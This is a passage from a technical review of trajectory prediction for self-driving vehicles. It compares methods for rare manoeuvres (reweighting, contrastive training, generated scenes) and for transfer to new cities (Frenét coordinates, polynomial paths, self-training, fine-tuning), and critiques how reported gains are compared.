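| Unchanged | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.32 | 1.02 |
| Resampling | 0.53 | 1.22 | 0.37 | 1.33 |
| Reweighting by inverse frequency | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 1.67 |
| Contrastive | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.85 |

Reweighting reduced error on the hardest pedestrian cases but raised the overall error by 75%. On nuScenes, both resampling and reweighting increased error even on the hardest cases. For a network that predicts positions in camera images, however, reweighting cut the error on the hardest 1% from 36.2 to 16.2, compared with 27.5 for the contrastive method. It also raised that network's overall error from 7.1 to 14.5.

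In *FEND*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report a much smaller effect for the same base network on ETH-UCY. Reweighting left the overall error at 0.32 m and lowered the error on the hardest 1% of cases only from 2.54 m to 2.47 m. This is probably because they balanced the classes in an additional task, sorting cases by Kalman error, so the loss on the predicted paths would have kept its original weights. "Reweighting" in a results table can therefore refer to quite different procedures.

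Undersampling speeds up training. Zhang and colleagues removed a fifth of the nuScenes training data, choosing only cases that their baseline had predicted well throughout training. The final error on the hardest 1% fell from 4.43 m to 3.10 m, while the overall error stayed at 0.32 m. They also fitted a smooth density to the 20 predicted paths and measured its negative logarithm at the true path. Over all cases, this score rose from −0.14 to 0.18, so the density at the true path fell by about 27% even though the overall distance error did not change.

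### How weights distort the probabilities

Giving a manoeuvre a weight of w in training multiplies its predicted odds by w. In the earlier example, 80 of the 260 cars that slow down turn, or 31%. With a ninefold weight on turns, those 80 cars count as 720, and the best prediction for the probability of a turn becomes 720 / (720 + 180) = 80%. For cars that do not slow down, the predicted probability rises from 3% to 20%. If the self-driving vehicle pulls out because of the 80% prediction, the approaching car will drive straight on in 69% of cases.

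As with selecting recordings, the distortion arises because the weight depends on what the car did next. A weight that depends only on the place is safer. Suppose that each of the 50 cases at rare junctions in the earlier example gets a weight of 19, whether the car turns or not. A network that can distinguish the two types of junction still learns the true shares of turns, 10% at common junctions and 60% at rare ones. A network that cannot distinguish them predicts 35% everywhere instead of 12.5%, so its errors become equally large at both types. Weights based on Kalman error or on a network's own error also depend on the future path, so they can distort the probabilities in the same way as weights on turns.

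Reweighting has an advantage over oversampling because a developer can apply the weight to only part of a best-of-K loss. In the earlier six-mode example, the turning mode disappeared when only one car in 1,000 turned. A tenfold weight on the distance part of the loss makes those turns count as if they were about 1% of the data, which is enough to give them a mode. If the part that trains the probabilities keeps its original weights, that mode should still receive a probability of about 0.1%. This result follows from the form of the loss, but it needs testing on a real network, where both parts train the same internal features. A developer who weights the whole loss has to correct the probabilities afterwards.

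### When weights lose their effect

Weights can also have almost no effect in a large network. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2019) found that weights influenced deep classifiers early in training but that the effect then faded. A network that fits every training label has almost no loss left, so multiplying that loss by a larger weight changes little. L2 regularisation, which penalises large network parameters, and batch normalisation, which rescales the network's internal signals, restored some of the effect. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not.

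Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2023) generalise this finding theoretically in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. They show that a broad family of reweighting methods leads very large networks to nearly the same solution as unweighted training, even with a little regularisation.

It is unclear how far these results apply to trajectory predictors. No network can fit both outcomes for a slowing car unless it memorises incidental details of each scene, and developers usually stop training before that happens. Makansi and colleagues also measured the large increases in overall error with Trajectron++, so weights still affected that predictor. A larger predictor trained for longer might behave differently.

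A simple way to check whether the weights worked is to average the model's predictions over held-out recordings. In the slowing-car example, ninefold weights that worked would raise the average predicted probability of a turn from 10% to about 36%. If the average stays near 10%, the weights have not changed the probabilities.

### Contrastive training

Contrastive training changes the network's internal representation of scenes rather than the weights given to training examples. The network turns each scene into a list of numbers, called a feature vector, and a decoder uses it to predict paths. Makansi and colleagues plotted these vectors and found the hard cases scattered among easy ones. For example, a pedestrian about to follow a group had nearly the same features as pedestrians walking alone, and the network predicted the same kind of path for all of them.

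To bring hard cases together, they first give every training case i a difficulty score, the error of a Kalman filter. In each batch of training cases, those with a score close to that of case i are its positives, and those with a very different score are its negatives. With zᵢ for the feature vector of case i, an additional loss compares the vectors:

Lᵢ = −average over positives j of log [ exp(zᵢ·zⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(zᵢ·zₖ / τ) ]

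The product zᵢ·zⱼ is large when two vectors are similar. The sum over k covers all the cases compared with case i, and τ, set to 0.5, controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. Suppose a hard case has a similarity of 0.3 to another hard case and 0.9 to each of two easy ones. The fraction is then 1.82 / (1.82 + 6.05 + 6.05) = 0.13, and the loss is 2.03. If training changes the similarities to 0.9 for the other hard case and 0.3 for each easy one, the loss falls to 0.47.

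The total loss is the usual prediction loss plus λ times the contrastive loss. Makansi and colleagues chose λ separately for each dataset, with values from 1 to 150. When they trained with the contrastive loss alone, all hard cases ended up in the same place in feature space, and the features became useless for prediction.

This method assumes that cases of similar difficulty share features that the network can detect in advance. Calculating the Kalman error requires the true future trajectory, so the error is available only during training. Afterwards, the network has to recognise a hard case from the road user's past motion and surroundings. Makansi and colleagues show this failing for a pedestrian who suddenly turns back. In other examples, a turning car's features stayed among those of easy cases, or an easy case's features moved in among those of hard ones.

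On the hardest 1% of cases, contrastive training reduced the final error by 18% for pedestrians and 17% for nuScenes vehicles, without increasing the overall error. It also leaves the frequencies in the prediction loss unchanged, so unlike weighting, it does not multiply the predicted odds of a rare manoeuvre. But when Zhang and colleagues tested it on pedestrians, the density score over all cases worsened from −0.42 to −0.22, although the overall distance error stayed the same.

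### Grouping cases by motion or training history

Wang and colleagues objected that a single difficulty score groups unlike cases together. A sharp turn and a sudden acceleration may have the same Kalman error but need different predictions. FEND therefore groups paths by shape. A small network compresses each complete path, past and future, into a feature vector, and K-means sorts these vectors into 20, 50 and 100 clusters. Each cluster's prototype is the average of its vectors. During training, the contrastive loss pulls each case towards its prototype and the other members of its cluster, and pushes it away from other clusters. FEND switches this loss off for cases that the network already predicts well.

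On ETH-UCY, clustering complete paths reduced the final error on the hardest 1% from 2.54 m to 2.23 m, while clustering without the future part of the path reduced it only to 2.41 m. The full FEND method, which also has a special decoder, reduced it to 2.13 m, but the error on the easiest 95% rose from 0.26 m to 0.27 m. Wang and colleagues also added FEND to Y-Net, another predictor, and tested it on the Stanford Drone Dataset, where the final error fell by 19% on the hardest 1% and rose by 3% on the easiest 95%.

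TrACT (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) groups cases by how well a baseline model learned them. On nuScenes, 66% of cases were "easy", 20% "trained" (errors that started high and ended low), 11% "confusing" and 4% "hard". Each case has a feature vector that includes information about the map and nearby road users. TrACT averages these vectors within each group to form a prototype, then uses the four prototypes in the contrastive loss during a second training run.

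With TrACT, the final error on the hardest 1% of cases was 2.65 m, compared with 3.09 m for the method of Makansi and colleagues and 4.43 m for the baseline. The share of these cases with at least one predicted point off the road fell from 6.5% to 4.0%. The results depend on the boundaries between the four groups. One choice of boundaries lowered the error on the hardest 1% to 2.50 m but raised the overall error from 0.31 m to 0.39 m.

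### AMD and SAIL

More recent contrastive methods use newer base networks and update the clusters during training. *AMD* (Rao, Liao et al., 2025) first alters each vehicle's observed track by removing redundant points, shifting the whole track, hiding random points or keeping only one stretch of it. A contrastive loss pulls the features of the original and altered tracks together and pushes them away from the most similar features of other cases. K-means regularly sorts the features into clusters, and a second contrastive loss pulls the features in each cluster together, with weights that stop large clusters from dominating.

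The most informative test of AMD compares it with the same network without these additions. On nuScenes, the additions lowered the final error on the hardest 1% by 31%, from 2.41 m to 1.66 m. The error on the easiest 95% also fell, from 0.23 m to 0.16 m. When Rao and colleagues removed one component at a time, leaving out the altered tracks increased the hardest-1% error the most, to 2.05 m. Altering tracks is also the simplest component to add to an existing predictor, although they did not test it alone.

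SAIL, published by Rao and colleagues in 2026, chooses the alteration for each track from its prediction error, collision risk and complexity of motion. The network also learns to estimate these three scores. The cluster loss weights each pair of members in the same cluster by (1 − similarity)^η, so dissimilar pairs count for more. If η is 2, a pair with a similarity of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.01, and a pair with a similarity of 0.3 gets 0.49. Clusters are not used in the first 10 of 120 training passes, because the early features are too unreliable to group.

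On the hardest 1% of nuScenes cases, SAIL's final error is 1.58 m, slightly lower than AMD's 1.66 m. AMD's error is slightly lower on the hardest 5%, at 0.95 m compared with 0.98 m, and lower over all cases, at 0.21 m compared with 0.23 m. The SAIL paper's comparison with other methods omits AMD.

It does compare SAIL with Q-EANet, another predictor, by type of manoeuvre. The table gives minFDE in metres at six seconds.

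| Manoeuvre | Q-EANet | SAIL | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt acceleration | 1.14 | 1.01 | 11% |
| Abrupt braking | 1.15 | 1.08 | 6% |
| Abrupt lane change | 1.64 | 1.41 | 14% |
| Sharp turn | 1.37 | 1.28 | 7% |
| Normal driving | 0.89 | 0.78 | 12% |

The reduction is larger for normal driving than for sharp turns or abrupt braking. This suggests that the method improves prediction overall, with little sign that it specifically corrects imbalance. SAIL's results by manoeuvre at four and six seconds are also identical, to the centimetre, to those published for AMD. The two methods are unlikely to perform exactly alike on every manoeuvre, so one set of results probably appears in both papers. The table is therefore weak evidence for the newer method.

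### Specialised decoders

A predictor could also have separate decoders for common and rare motion, so that millions of straight drives cannot overwrite what it has learned about turns. But a decoder trained only on rare cases has very little data, and Wang and colleagues expect it to overfit badly. FEND instead uses a hypernetwork, a small network that adjusts the main decoder's parameters for each input. The hypernetwork is trained on all cases, but it produces different decoder parameters for a turning car than for one driving straight.

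The hypernetwork adds little by itself. On ETH-UCY, it lowered the error on the hardest 1% of examples from 2.54 m to 2.46 m. Adding it to the clustering of complete paths lowered that error from 2.23 m to 2.13 m. The hypernetwork depends on features that already separate the kinds of motion. On nuScenes, Wang and colleagues had to switch off the resampling in the original training program, probably because the repeated examples made the hypernetwork overfit.

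A mixture of experts has several decoders, called experts, and a gate that sets how much each one contributes. At a junction, the gate has to estimate whether a slowing car will turn, which is the original prediction problem. If it sends slowing cars only to the expert for straight driving, the expert for turning cannot improve the prediction, however accurate its paths are. The gate is also trained on the same imbalanced data, so it needs to be tested separately on rare cases. Separate experts make most sense where the input reliably identifies the group, as it does for cyclists and pedestrians.

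### Generated rare cases

*Generative Active Learning for Long-tail Trajectory Prediction via Controllable Diffusion Model* introduces GALTraj, a method that creates new training scenes without changing the predictor. Training first runs normally for two-thirds of its usual length. After each further pass through the data, the method selects every scene in which, for at least one road user, the best of six predicted paths has an average error above a threshold. A diffusion model, which generates traffic by gradually removing noise, then produces new futures for these scenes.

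The amount of noise controls how far a generated path can depart from the recorded one. For road users whose paths the predictor got wrong, generation starts from the recorded future with noise from the first quarter of the diffusion process, which largely preserves their rare behaviour. For road users that interact with them, the noise comes from 60% of the way through the process. Everyone else starts from pure noise and can behave quite differently, though guidance keeps them on the road and away from collisions.

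Because all versions of a scene begin with the same recorded past, the program also shifts the time window forward so that some generated motion becomes part of the input. New scenes are initially the most likely to be selected for training, and a minimum selection probability for older data keeps common driving in the mix. The paper reports large gains on rare cases and smaller gains on common cases for QCNet and MTR on Waymo and Argoverse 2 data. All the compared methods use the same number of training examples per pass, so the gains do not come simply from more examples.

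Better predictions on recorded test cases show that the generated scenes are useful, but not that they are realistic. The rare road user's path is plausible because it stays close to a recording, but this also means that GALTraj creates new surroundings for known rare behaviour and few new kinds of behaviour. The other road users follow patterns that the diffusion model learned from ordinary traffic, so they may react to a sudden U-turn more smoothly than real drivers would. The guidance against collisions also makes near misses less likely, although those are among the cases developers most need.

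Selecting scenes by prediction error can also amplify tracking faults. If faulty tracking makes a parked car appear to jump sideways, the predictor will get its path wrong and GALTraj will generate more examples of the fault. A developer should watch a sample of the selected scenes and compare speeds, braking and gaps in the generated traffic with those in recordings. Generated scenes also change how often rare behaviour occurs in training, so they can distort the predicted probabilities, as oversampling can.

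### Why the reported gains are hard to compare

The choice of test cases can more than double a reported gain. Wang and colleagues tested the networks that Makansi and colleagues had trained on ETH-UCY. Contrastive training had reduced the final error by 18% on the 1% of cases where a Kalman filter had the largest errors, but by 8% on the 1% where the baseline network had the largest errors.

As noted earlier, *FEND* reports a baseline error of 3.09 m on the hardest 1% of nuScenes cases, while TrACT reports 4.43 m. A difference in settings, described in an appendix to *FEND*, probably explains the mismatch. The baseline had learned to predict six time steps, but the main test in *FEND* used a setting of eight. With six, Wang and colleagues measured a baseline error of 4.63 m, close to TrACT's figure. The gain from the method of Makansi and colleagues also depends on this setting. It is 8%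 in the main test and 29% with six steps.

Part of the gain in TrACT probably comes from the circular choice of test cases described earlier. Removing easy examples and adding the contrastive loss are very different changes, yet their final errors on the hardest 1% to 5% of cases agree to within 3 cm at every level (3.10 m and 3.09 m on the hardest 1%). One would expect such agreement if any second model would have produced much of the improvement. Retraining the unchanged baseline from a different random start and testing it on the same cases would measure this effect.

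The nuScenes results for AMD and SAIL are also for predictions two seconds ahead, compared with three for TrACT. At three seconds, SAIL's final error over all cases is 0.34 m with 25 paths, compared with 0.31 m for TrACT with only 20. If SAIL's error on the hardest 1% grows at the same rate as its overall error, it would be about 2.3 m at three seconds. Its lead over TrACT would then shrink from 40% to about 12%.

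Most of these methods have been shown to work only on nuScenes and a few pedestrian scenes, often with Trajectron++ as the base network. GALTraj's tests are more relevant because they use larger datasets and newer predictors. An 18% gain on a few hours of driving may not carry over to a predictor trained on thousands of hours, because the larger dataset may already contain enough turns, or its remaining hard cases may be impossible to predict from the input.

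Best-of-K distance also leaves out the probabilities assigned to the predicted paths, so a method can improve its score on rare turns just by moving one of its 20 paths into the side street. The density score in TrACT is more informative, but it weights the 20 sampled paths equally, so it does not test the probabilities that a planner receives.

### Choosing a method

The remedy should depend on the kind of error. If the set of predicted paths often contains no turn, a moderate weight on the distance part of the loss is the easiest remedy to try. If the paths are good but turns have the wrong probability, stronger weights are likely to make the error worse, and the probabilities need to be corrected separately.

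Undersampling is worth trying when training is expensive and most recordings show near-identical driving. If rare cases can be distinguished from common ones in the input but the network treats them alike, contrastive training is a reasonable next step. Its extra loss is used only during training, so it adds no computation while the vehicle is driving. Altered tracks are easier to add than contrastive training, and the AMD results suggest they account for a good part of the gain.

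A specialised decoder is harder to justify from the FEND results, since it adds parameters to the deployed model for an improvement of a few per cent. Generating scenes makes sense when a developer has a reliable traffic simulator but too few recordings of the rare behaviour to learn from. New recordings are still better when the developer can afford them, because they can contain behaviour that no generator has learned.

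Before adopting any of these methods, a developer should train the unchanged predictor and the modified one several times each, using the same data, prediction horizon and number of predicted paths. The developer should then test both on common driving and on a fixed set of rare cases chosen without using either model, scoring the predicted probabilities as well as the distance error.

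## Correcting a domain gap

How far a developer can correct a domain gap depends on the data available from the new place. The developer may have completed paths, tracks too short to show what each road user did next, or no recordings at all.

### Choosing training data by similarity

A developer with no recordings from the new place can still choose which existing recordings to train on. Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, propose a similarity score for this choice. They trained one encoder network on 24 datasets together. The encoder turns each road user's past motion, neighbours and lane map into 32 numbers, which two other networks use to reconstruct the past and predict the future. After training, the researchers discard those two networks and describe each dataset by the mean and covariance of these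 numbers across its road users, assuming the numbers follow a bell-shaped distribution.

The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new place E from the training data T:

D(E‖T) = average over cases from E of log [density of the case in E / density of the case in T]

The divergence is large when cases that are common in the new place are rare in the training data. It also depends on which dataset is used for training. Suppose a single number describes each case, with the same mean in both datasets but a standard deviation of 1 in the new place and 3 in the training data. The divergence is then 0.65. If the standard deviations are swapped, it rises to 2.90, because many cases in the new place lie outside what the training data cover. Westny and colleagues calculate a divergence of 358 when Waymo is the training data and nuScenes is the new place, and 36,602 when the two are swapped.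 This fits the finding that models transfer much better from Waymo to nuScenes than from nuScenes to Waymo.

The score was tested by training a reduced version of QCNet on each of 24 datasets and running it on the other 23 without adaptation. Over the 552 pairs, the rank correlation between divergence and minADE at three seconds was 0.811. The ratio of the two datasets' average speeds, which takes minutes to compute, had a correlation of 0.624 with minADE. Two symmetric distances between the same sets of numbers reached only 0.47 and 0.48.

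The correlation of 0.811 probably overstates how well the score ranks candidate datasets for one city. Five of the 24 datasets contain only pedestrians, so 190 of the 552 pairs combine one of them with a dataset that includes vehicles, and a developer could reject those pairs without a score. The raw error also depends on how hard the test dataset is, which doesn't vary when a developer ranks sources for a fixed destination. The researchers ranked sources for one destination, Argoverse, and predictors pretrained on closer datasets generally did better after further training on Argoverse.

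Some of the rankings are surprising. In a version of the encoder trained without Waymo data, the closest source for nuScenes is SIND, a set of drone recordings from signal-controlled junctions in China. Its divergence is 37, compared with 134 for Waymo. SIND may be an underused source, but the score doesn't account for dataset size, so it is best used to shortlist sources for an actual transfer test.

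Computing the score requires some tracks from the new place, but short ones are enough because the encoder uses only the past part of each track. A developer who has none must use a substitute, such as public drone recordings from the same country.

### How far more data from elsewhere can go

The power law that Baniodeh and colleagues found at Waymo describes how loss falls on recordings like those in the training set. The error in an unfamiliar place may fall more slowly. The UniTraj results of Feng and colleagues give a rough estimate of the difference. Training AutoBot on 1.8 million Waymo examples instead of 30,000 reduced its brier-minFDE by 23% on Waymo data, 20% on Argoverse 2 and 16% on nuScenes, so most of the benefit carried over to the other datasets.

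Adding Waymo data was still a slow way to close the gap. If the error on Argoverse 2 kept falling at the same rate, AutoBot would need about 13 million Waymo examples to match what it achieved with 30,000 local ones, or about 400 for each local example. This extrapolation is very uncertain because it relies on two data points and one small network, and a larger network would probably make better use of the extra data. But it suggests that a few weeks of local recording can help more than buying a very large amount of data from elsewhere.

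### Road-aligned coordinates

A predictor can also transfer better if its input leaves out irrelevant differences between domains. A car that follows its lane at 10 m/s for three seconds travels 30 m along any road, but its final position relative to its starting point depends on how the road bends.

| Road | Metres ahead and to the left | Metres along the lane and off its centre |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | (30.0, 0.0) | (30, 0) |
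| Left bend, radius 50 m | (28.2, 8.7) | (30, 0) |
| Left bend, radius 25 m | (23.3, 15.9) | (30, 0) |

The right-hand column uses Frenét coordinates, which give the distance along a reference line and the offset from it. A network trained only on straight roads can predict (30, 0) on a bend, and converting that prediction back using the map gives a curved path.

Ye, Zhou and Wang (2023), in *Improving the Generalizability of Trajectory Prediction Models with Frenét-Based Domain Normalization*, tested this conversion on the original Argoverse dataset. They sorted the scenes into ten clusters by lane features and held out three with unfamiliar road shapes. The table gives minFDE in metres at three seconds for five prediction models from that period.

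| Predictor | Familiar roads, ordinary | Familiar roads, road-aligned | Unfamiliar roads, ordinary | Unfamiliar roads, road-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1.39 | 1.72 | 3.75 | 2.02 |
| LSTM | 4.42 | 4.43 | 4.73 | 4.45 |
| WIMP | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.25 | 1.15 |
| LaneGCN | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.16 | 1.12 |
| HiVT | 1.21 | 1.24 | 1.38 | 1.26 |

The conversion helps the nearest-neighbour method most, because that method looks up similar recorded paths and has no other way to adapt them to a new road. However, it also makes that method 24% worse on familiar roads. LaneGCN already receives detailed information about lane positions, so it had little to gain. Ye and colleagues regard the small losses on familiar roads as a trade-off for better generalisation.

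The difficult step is choosing the reference line. Ye and colleagues compare each lane's centre line with the car's past track in distance and shape, and take the best match. At a junction, the lane that goes straight on and the lane that turns right may share their first 50 m, so the past track fits both equally well. If the program picks the straight lane and the car turns, the turn is as irregular in road-aligned coordinates as in ordinary ones. The conversion can also hide the lane's curvature, which is useful because drivers slow down for tight bends. A developer who uses it should keep the curvature as a separate input.

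Cities differ in more than road shape. *STraj* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the same conversion to predictors trained in one Argoverse city and tested in another, using Miami and Pittsburgh. The conversion reduced LaneGCN's minFDE from 4.82 m to 3.68 m when the model was trained in Pittsburgh and tested in Miami. In the other direction, it reduced LaneGCN's error only from 2.67 m to 2.58 m and increased that of HPNet, a newer predictor, from 2.28 m to 2.39 m.

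### Polynomial paths

Tracks and maps also contain noise and conventions specific to one dataset's sensors and software. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving via Polynomial Representations* (Yao, Yan and colleagues, 2024) removes much of this by replacing lists of points with smooth curves. Five seconds of history at ten positions a second takes 100 numbers as a list of points, but 12 as two polynomials of degree 5, one for each coordinate. These polynomials cannot follow the jitter between one position and the next. Lanes become polynomials of degree 3, and the program halves any lane segment that doesn't fit to within 10 cm. The predicted paths are polynomials of degree 6.

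The resulting predictor has about 345,000 parameters, less than a twentieth of QCNet's. Two versions of it, EP-F and EP-Q, appeared earlier in the tests between Argoverse 2 and Waymo. The researchers also varied which road users contribute to the training loss, as tracks in an Argoverse 2 scene other than the one marked for scoring can also serve as training examples. The table gives minFDE in metres at 4.1 seconds on Waymo data after training on Argoverse 2.

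| Predictor | K = 1, trained on one per scene | K = 1, trained on all | K = 6, trained on one per scene | K = 6, trained on all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 4.32 | 3.37 | 1.38 | 1.02 |
| Polynomial | 3.56 | 2.94 | 1.41 | 1.15 |

Polynomial representations improve the most probable path but not the best of six, for which QCNet remains more accurate. Training on all road users improves both measures by 18–26% for both predictors and needs no new representation. This training helped only when the other road users were weighted equally and six paths were predicted for each of them. Forecast-MAE predicts one path for each and gives them a lower weight, and its error with K = 1 hardly changed (4.37 m and 4.34 m).

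Training on all road users raised the polynomial predictor's errors on Argoverse 2 itself by 5% with K = 6 and 8% with K = 1, so an in-distribution test would have led the researchers to reject this change for that predictor.

A smaller network might transfer better simply because it has less capacity to memorise a dataset. To check this, Yao and colleagues shrank QCNet and Forecast-MAE to about the size of their own polynomial predictor. Their predictor still lost less accuracy on Waymo data, and its best-of-six error there was lower than the reduced QCNet's. The representation therefore seems to improve transfer beyond the effect of small size.

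They also added mirror images of the training scenes. For EP-F, this lowered the final error of the most probable path on Argoverse 2 from 2.56 m to 2.50 m but raised it on Waymo data from 3.45 m to 3.53 m. One possible reason for the increase is that mirroring turns right-hand traffic into left-hand traffic, which no city in either dataset has. Mirroring might help a model trained in Pittsburgh make predictions in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, but none of these studies tried it.

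Other smooth representations work on the same principle. *RetroMotion* (2025) describes each predicted path with 16 coefficients of low-frequency cosine waves instead of 80 positions, and reports that a model trained on Waymo data generalises well to Argoverse 2. The dissertation *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* extends polynomials to a diffusion model that generates the futures of a whole traffic scene.

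### Physics-guided causal models

Cars obey the same mechanics in every city. Zong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving*, build this into the network with the bicycle model, which treats a car as having one front and one rear wheel. With position (x, y), heading θ, speed v, steering angle δ, wheelbase L and acceleration a, its equations are

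dx/dt = v cos θ, dy/dt = v sin θ, dθ/dt = v tan δ / L, dv/dt = a

A small network estimates the turning rate and the acceleration, and a numerical solver uses them to compute a path over six seconds. The predictor repeats this with different parameters to produce six paths. Attention layers then adjust these paths to fit the map and the other road users.

The equations constrain the output less than the name suggests. Because the small network supplies the turning rate directly, the relation between steering angle, speed and turning rate no longer applies, so a stationary car could rotate. The solver's path always follows the direction the car is facing, but the attention layers come after the solver, so the final prediction may not.

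The "causal" part concerns the map. The network encodes the map as a list of features, with the first half assumed to be valid everywhere and the second half specific to a city. During training, it makes one prediction with all the features and another with random numbers in place of the second half, and the loss penalises any difference between the two. This is meant to move everything that matters in all cities into the first half. However, the loss never compares one city with another, so it does not directly measure which features vary between them. The procedure may work mainly by making the predictor less dependent on details of the map.

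Zong and colleagues tested the model without any data from the destination. The table compares its results at six seconds, averaged over three training runs, with the best result among eight other methods on each measure.

| Training and test data | MinFDE, new model | MinFDE, best other | Brier-minFDE, new model | Brier-minFDE, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan (Pittsburgh) to nuScenes | 2.21 | 2.62 | 2.86 | 3.30 |
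| Waymo to nuPlan | 1.95 | 2.03 | 2.56 | 2.62 |

The gain in minFDE is 16% after training on Pittsburgh data but only 4% after training on Waymo data. Zong and colleagues suggest that other predictors learn relationships that generalise once they have enough data. But the amount of data can hardly explain the difference, because they used 35,000 scenes from Pittsburgh and about 49,000 from Waymo, a random tenth of its training set. The variety of Waymo's scenes is a better explanation, though the two tests also have different target domains.

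They also removed each part in turn. Without the bicycle model, the minFDE on nuScenes rose from 2.01 m to 2.53 m, and without the separation of map features it rose to 2.65 m. Both reduced versions are about as accurate as Wayformer, the best competitor, at 2.62 m. The complete model's error is 2.01 m in this comparison but 2.21 m in the main one. That difference is about half the model's lead over Wayformer in the main comparison, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. The model also takes 37 ms per prediction, compared with Wayformer's 14 ms, and its equations don't describe pedestrians.

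None of these representations can supply a local habit or base rate.

### Self-training on the model's own predictions

Recorded tracks supply their own labels, so a developer who has eight-second tracks from the new city should split them into histories and futures and train on them directly. Self-training is for tracks that end too soon for this, for example because road users disappear behind buildings or the tracking software keeps losing them. Researchers who study self-training usually simulate this situation by hiding the futures.

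In self-training, a predictor trained in the old city predicts paths in the new one. Training then continues on both the true paths from the old city and these predictions, which are called pseudo-labels. After each pass through the data, the improved predictor produces new pseudo-labels.

Many of the pseudo-labels are wrong, so STraj keeps only those that stay consistent with its predictions from earlier passes. It then discards labels whose confidence is below the median for the new city. A contrastive loss also makes the features of road users with similar paths more similar, whichever city they come from.

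The consistency measure is the cosine similarity between two lists of coordinates. It ignores length, so a path of 5, 10 and 15 m straight ahead is perfectly consistent with one of 10, 20 and 30 m, although the second car is twice as fast. The threshold of 0.87 also allows large differences in direction. In the worked example at the start, the straight path and the true right turn end 15 m apart, but their three positions have a cosine similarity of 0.93. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also tried requiring a small distance between the paths, but the results got worse because the stricter test removed too many labels.

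The table gives minFDE in metres at three seconds with K = 6. The last column gives the share of the gap that STraj closed, where the gap is the difference in minFDE between no adaptation and training on the true paths from the new city.

| Predictor and move | No adaptation | STraj | True paths | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN, Miami to Pittsburgh | 2.67 | 2.59 | 1.49 | 7% |
| LaneGCN, Pittsburgh to Miami | 4.82 | 2.79 | 1.42 | 60% |
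| HPNet, Miami to Pittsburgh | 2.28 | 1.84 | 1.22 | 42% |
| HPNet, Pittsburgh to Miami | 3.89 | 2.25 | 1.35 | 65% |

STraj helped much more when the original gap was large. In one case, it raised the average error of LaneGCN's most probable path in Miami from 2.68 m to 2.89 m. The pseudo-labels produced only part of the improvement. For LaneGCN's most probable path in Pittsburgh, they accounted for 0.44 m of the 1.01 m reduction in final error. Hiding parts of the scene during pretraining accounted for 0.16 m, and the contrastive loss for 0.41 m.

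### How self-training reinforces a bias

Both of STraj's filters measure whether the predictor agrees with itself. A systematic error passes them easily, because the predictor makes it every time.

The earlier predictor gives a slowing car in the new city a 31% chance of turning, but 73% of them turn. STraj uses the single most probable path as the label, so it labels every slowing car there "straight on". In the training data, 31% of slowing cars from the old city therefore turn and none from the new city appear to. If training uses equal numbers from each city and the network cannot tell the cities apart, the best prediction falls to about 15%, so self-training moves the probability further from the true 73%.

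The confidence filter makes the labels even more one-sided. In the new city, 560 of every 1,000 cars do not slow down, and the predictor is 97% confident that each of them will go straight. The filter keeps only the most confident half of the labels, so every label it keeps comes from this group and is "straight on", although 40% of the city's cars turn.

A safer choice is to draw each label at random according to the predicted probabilities. The slowing cars would then be labeled "turn" 31% of the time, which leaves the error unchanged instead of increasing it. Poibrenski, Nozarian and colleagues (2023) do something similar in *Uncertainty-aware pseudo labels for domain adaptation in pedestrian trajectory prediction*. They run the predictor 20 times with random parts of the network switched off and pick one of the 20 paths as the label, which worked better than taking the average. They weight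 each label in the loss by the inverse of the variance of the 20 paths, so a label with a variance of 0.25 m² gets four times the weight of one with a variance of 1 m².

In tests on five pedestrian scenes, labels with a lower variance had smaller errors on average. But a low variance only means that the 20 versions of the network agree. If they all learned the same wrong base rate, their agreement is weak evidence that the labels are accurate in the new place.

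Self-training is therefore most useful for predicting the shape and speed of paths in unfamiliar surroundings. A developer should first obtain at least a few hundred completed paths for testing, then compare the share of predicted turns before and after self-training. If those paths are available, training on some of them may be better than self-training.

### Fine-tuning and forgetting

Completed paths show how road users behave in the new place, which self-training cannot provide. The simplest way to use them is fine-tuning, which continues training an existing predictor on the new examples, usually at a lower learning rate. Unlike training from scratch, fine-tuning can build on what the network has already learned about lanes, braking and right of way.

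Training on data from a new city can make the predictor less accurate in the old one, as happened to AutoBot when Feng and colleagues trained it on one dataset after another. Westny and colleagues measured this kind of loss for 20 combinations of five datasets. The predictor tended to lose more accuracy on the old dataset when the new one covered it less well (rank correlation 0.73, 95% interval 0.40 to 0.91). The similarity score can therefore give an early warning of the loss, though 20 combinations are too few to make that warning precise.

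Keeping some old examples in the training mix reduces forgetting, but the proportion matters. With a million old examples and 10,000 new ones, random sampling would make only 1% of the mix new. Giving both places equal shares would repeat each new example 100 times as often as each old one, so the model might memorise the new ones. Westny and colleagues trained their encoder on 24 datasets of very different sizes, and weighted each example by one over the square root of its dataset's size. In the example above, the same weighting would make about 9% of the mix new.

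Mixing training data from two cities works only if the network's inputs distinguish the cities wherever behaviour differs. Otherwise the network learns an average of the two behaviours, and the developer has to either add the missing distinction to the map, such as a rule about turning on red, or keep a separate version of the network for each city.

The test examples should come from junctions and days that the training examples do not include. A small local set may contain the same junction hundreds of times, and a predictor that has memorised that junction will look well adapted if it is tested there.

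### Adapters and meta-learning

Versions of a model for different cities can share one network and differ only in their adapters, which are small additions trained while the network's original parameters stay fixed. For example, a layer with 128 inputs and 128 outputs has a matrix W of 16,384 parameters. A low-rank adapter replaces W with W + BA, where B is 128 × 4 and A is 4 × 128. Training changes only the 1,024 parameters in B and A, about 6% of the number in W. Kothari and colleagues (2023) developed this approach for motion forecasting in *Motion Style Transfer*.

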